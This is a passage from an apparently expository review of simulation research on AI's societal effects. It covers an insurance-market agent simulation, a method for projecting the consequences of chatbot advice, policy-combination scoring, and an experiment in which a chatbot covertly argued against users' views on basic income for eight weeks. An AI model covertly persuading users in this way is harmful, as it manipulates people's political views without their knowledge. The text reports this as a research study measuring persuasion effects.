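| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital (start = 100) | 101.9 | 103.9 |
| Share of firms with insurance | None | 82.1% |

Adoption was higher with insurance in each pair of runs, by 6, 13 and 9 percentage points. The fall in bankruptcies is partly expected, because the program pays valid claims before it checks whether a firm has run out of cash. Real insurers often take longer, and a firm could fail while it waits.

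The increase in adoption comes partly from the simulation's rules. A firm adopts AI only if the language model gives it a readiness score above a threshold, which the researchers calculate with a formula and include in the prompt. When insurance is on sale, the formula lowers this threshold by up to 0.01. When it is not, the formula counts other firms' use of AI at only 80% of its actual level, which makes the firm more cautious. These adjustments are small compared with the threshold, which lies between 0.55 and 0.935, but they could determine whether firms close to it adopt AI. Yuan and colleagues varied premiums, losses, memory and other settings in 14 further comparisons, and insurance raised adoption in all of them. They did not vary these adjustments, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the increase comes from the protection that insurance provides.

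The results also depend on how firms' decisions are simulated. When simple rules replaced the language model in the market with insurance, 75.8% of firms used AI, but only 41.4% bought insurance and an average of 4.67 went bankrupt. Whether insurance prevents many bankruptcies therefore depends on how readily firms buy it. Yuan and colleagues checked general patterns against real surveys, such as whether larger firms are more likely to use AI, but these checks don't establish which level of coverage is more realistic.

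For structural risk, the simulation's most important omission is a failure that hits many firms at once. Each simulated firm makes its own mistakes, and the insurers can spread the cost. If one vendor's model failed for all its customers on the same day, the insurers would face all those claims at once and might not be able to pay. The simulation also leaves out that insured firms may become careless and that the riskiest firms may be the most eager to buy cover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the work as a proof of concept.

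This market has no workers either. More AI, fewer bankruptcies and more capital count as improvements, but Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to look the same from the outside. Distinguishing improvement from disempowerment would require simulated households whose wages and spending changed when firms adopted AI.

### Tracing the consequences of advice

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a chatbot's advice could affect society. Given a user's question and the chatbot's answer, a language model lists events that might follow if the user acted on the answer, then events that might follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time scale. For the most important events, it identifies groups who would be affected and lists concerns they might have. The chatbot then uses all this information to revise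 its answer.

In one example, a car engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine. The first answer explains how to build it. The projected events include an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advises strongly against the idea.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare these revised answers with answers from other methods on three sets of safety questions. Their method won between 52% and 92% of comparisons against the strongest alternative on each set when the chatbot was a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model. It did worst on long questions that disguised a harmful request as a story. The researchers also wrote 100 new questions to test whether a model notices indirect harm, and report an improvement of more than 20% on these.

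This is reasonable evidence that thinking through consequences makes a chatbot's answers safer, as judged by another language model, but not that the projected events would happen. Sun and colleagues removed the names and dates from the emissions example, but it is based on the Volkswagen scandal, which the model had very probably read about in training. Of the errors they catalogued in the projections, 71.6% were mistakes about cause and effect. The likelihood labels are also coarse (low, medium or high), and the method doesn't give precise probabilities that one event will lead to the next.

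There are also no interacting agents. A single model predicts how groups would react, much as the forecasters in the PolicyCast study predicted the effects of policies without living through them. This is a serious limitation for studying gradual disempowerment, because the harm may appear only when many people follow the same advice. Advising one firm to automate its call centre could be sensible and have no visible effect on the country, but giving every firm that advice might reduce what households can spend. A projection that starts from one user's question would probably miss this effect.

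*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to combinations of policies. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation by AI, which can be combined in just over two billion ways. A language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and another model scores how severe and widespread the harm now seems. A search program then looks for combinations that do well on this score, cost and public support. Barnett and colleagues stress that the scores reflect how much people would think a policy helps. The scores may be useful for deciding what to discuss first, but they don't show what the policy would do.

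### Setting the strength of AI persuasion

Persuasion by chatbots is one of the few links in the argument about culture that researchers have measured in people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and gave volunteers four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of those groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

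| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A modeller who applied the persuasive effect of chatbots measured in experiments with open conversations to all chatbot users would overestimate the average shift in opinion about tenfold. The estimates for the $1,500 payment differ even more. Among a million voters, they correspond to about 210,000 votes for open conversations and 10,000 for covert persuasion, though the true effect of covert persuasion on that question could be zero.

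Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunities. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the service. But this explains only part of the difference. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average shift among users who had such a conversation was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, so passing remarks were probably also less persuasive. A simulation should therefore have separate parameters for how often people encounter an argument and how much it moves them.

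It also needs an estimate of how long the effect lasts. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 16% of what remains is lost each week.

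For a rough calculation, suppose that each week covert persuasion adds the same amount and 16% of the accumulated shift fades. To reach 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, the weekly addition must be about 0.007. The total would then level off at about 0.046, however long the campaign went on. The weekly surveys found no clear growth over time, which is consistent with a small effect. The calculation ignores the increase in exposure during the last three weeks and uses a quite uncertain estimate of fading from another topic. A careful modeller would run the simulation with a range of values for both.

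A company could have a much larger effect by having its chatbot argue openly, but Velez and colleagues expect that users would notice and object, and that governments would find open persuasion easier to regulate. A simulation could include users' objections by letting them leave for a competitor, although the experiment does not show how many would.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often people who changed their minds went on to persuade their friends. That rate would determine whether a one-point shift grows, and researchers would have to measure it in people before they could learn anything about the outcome from a simulated society.
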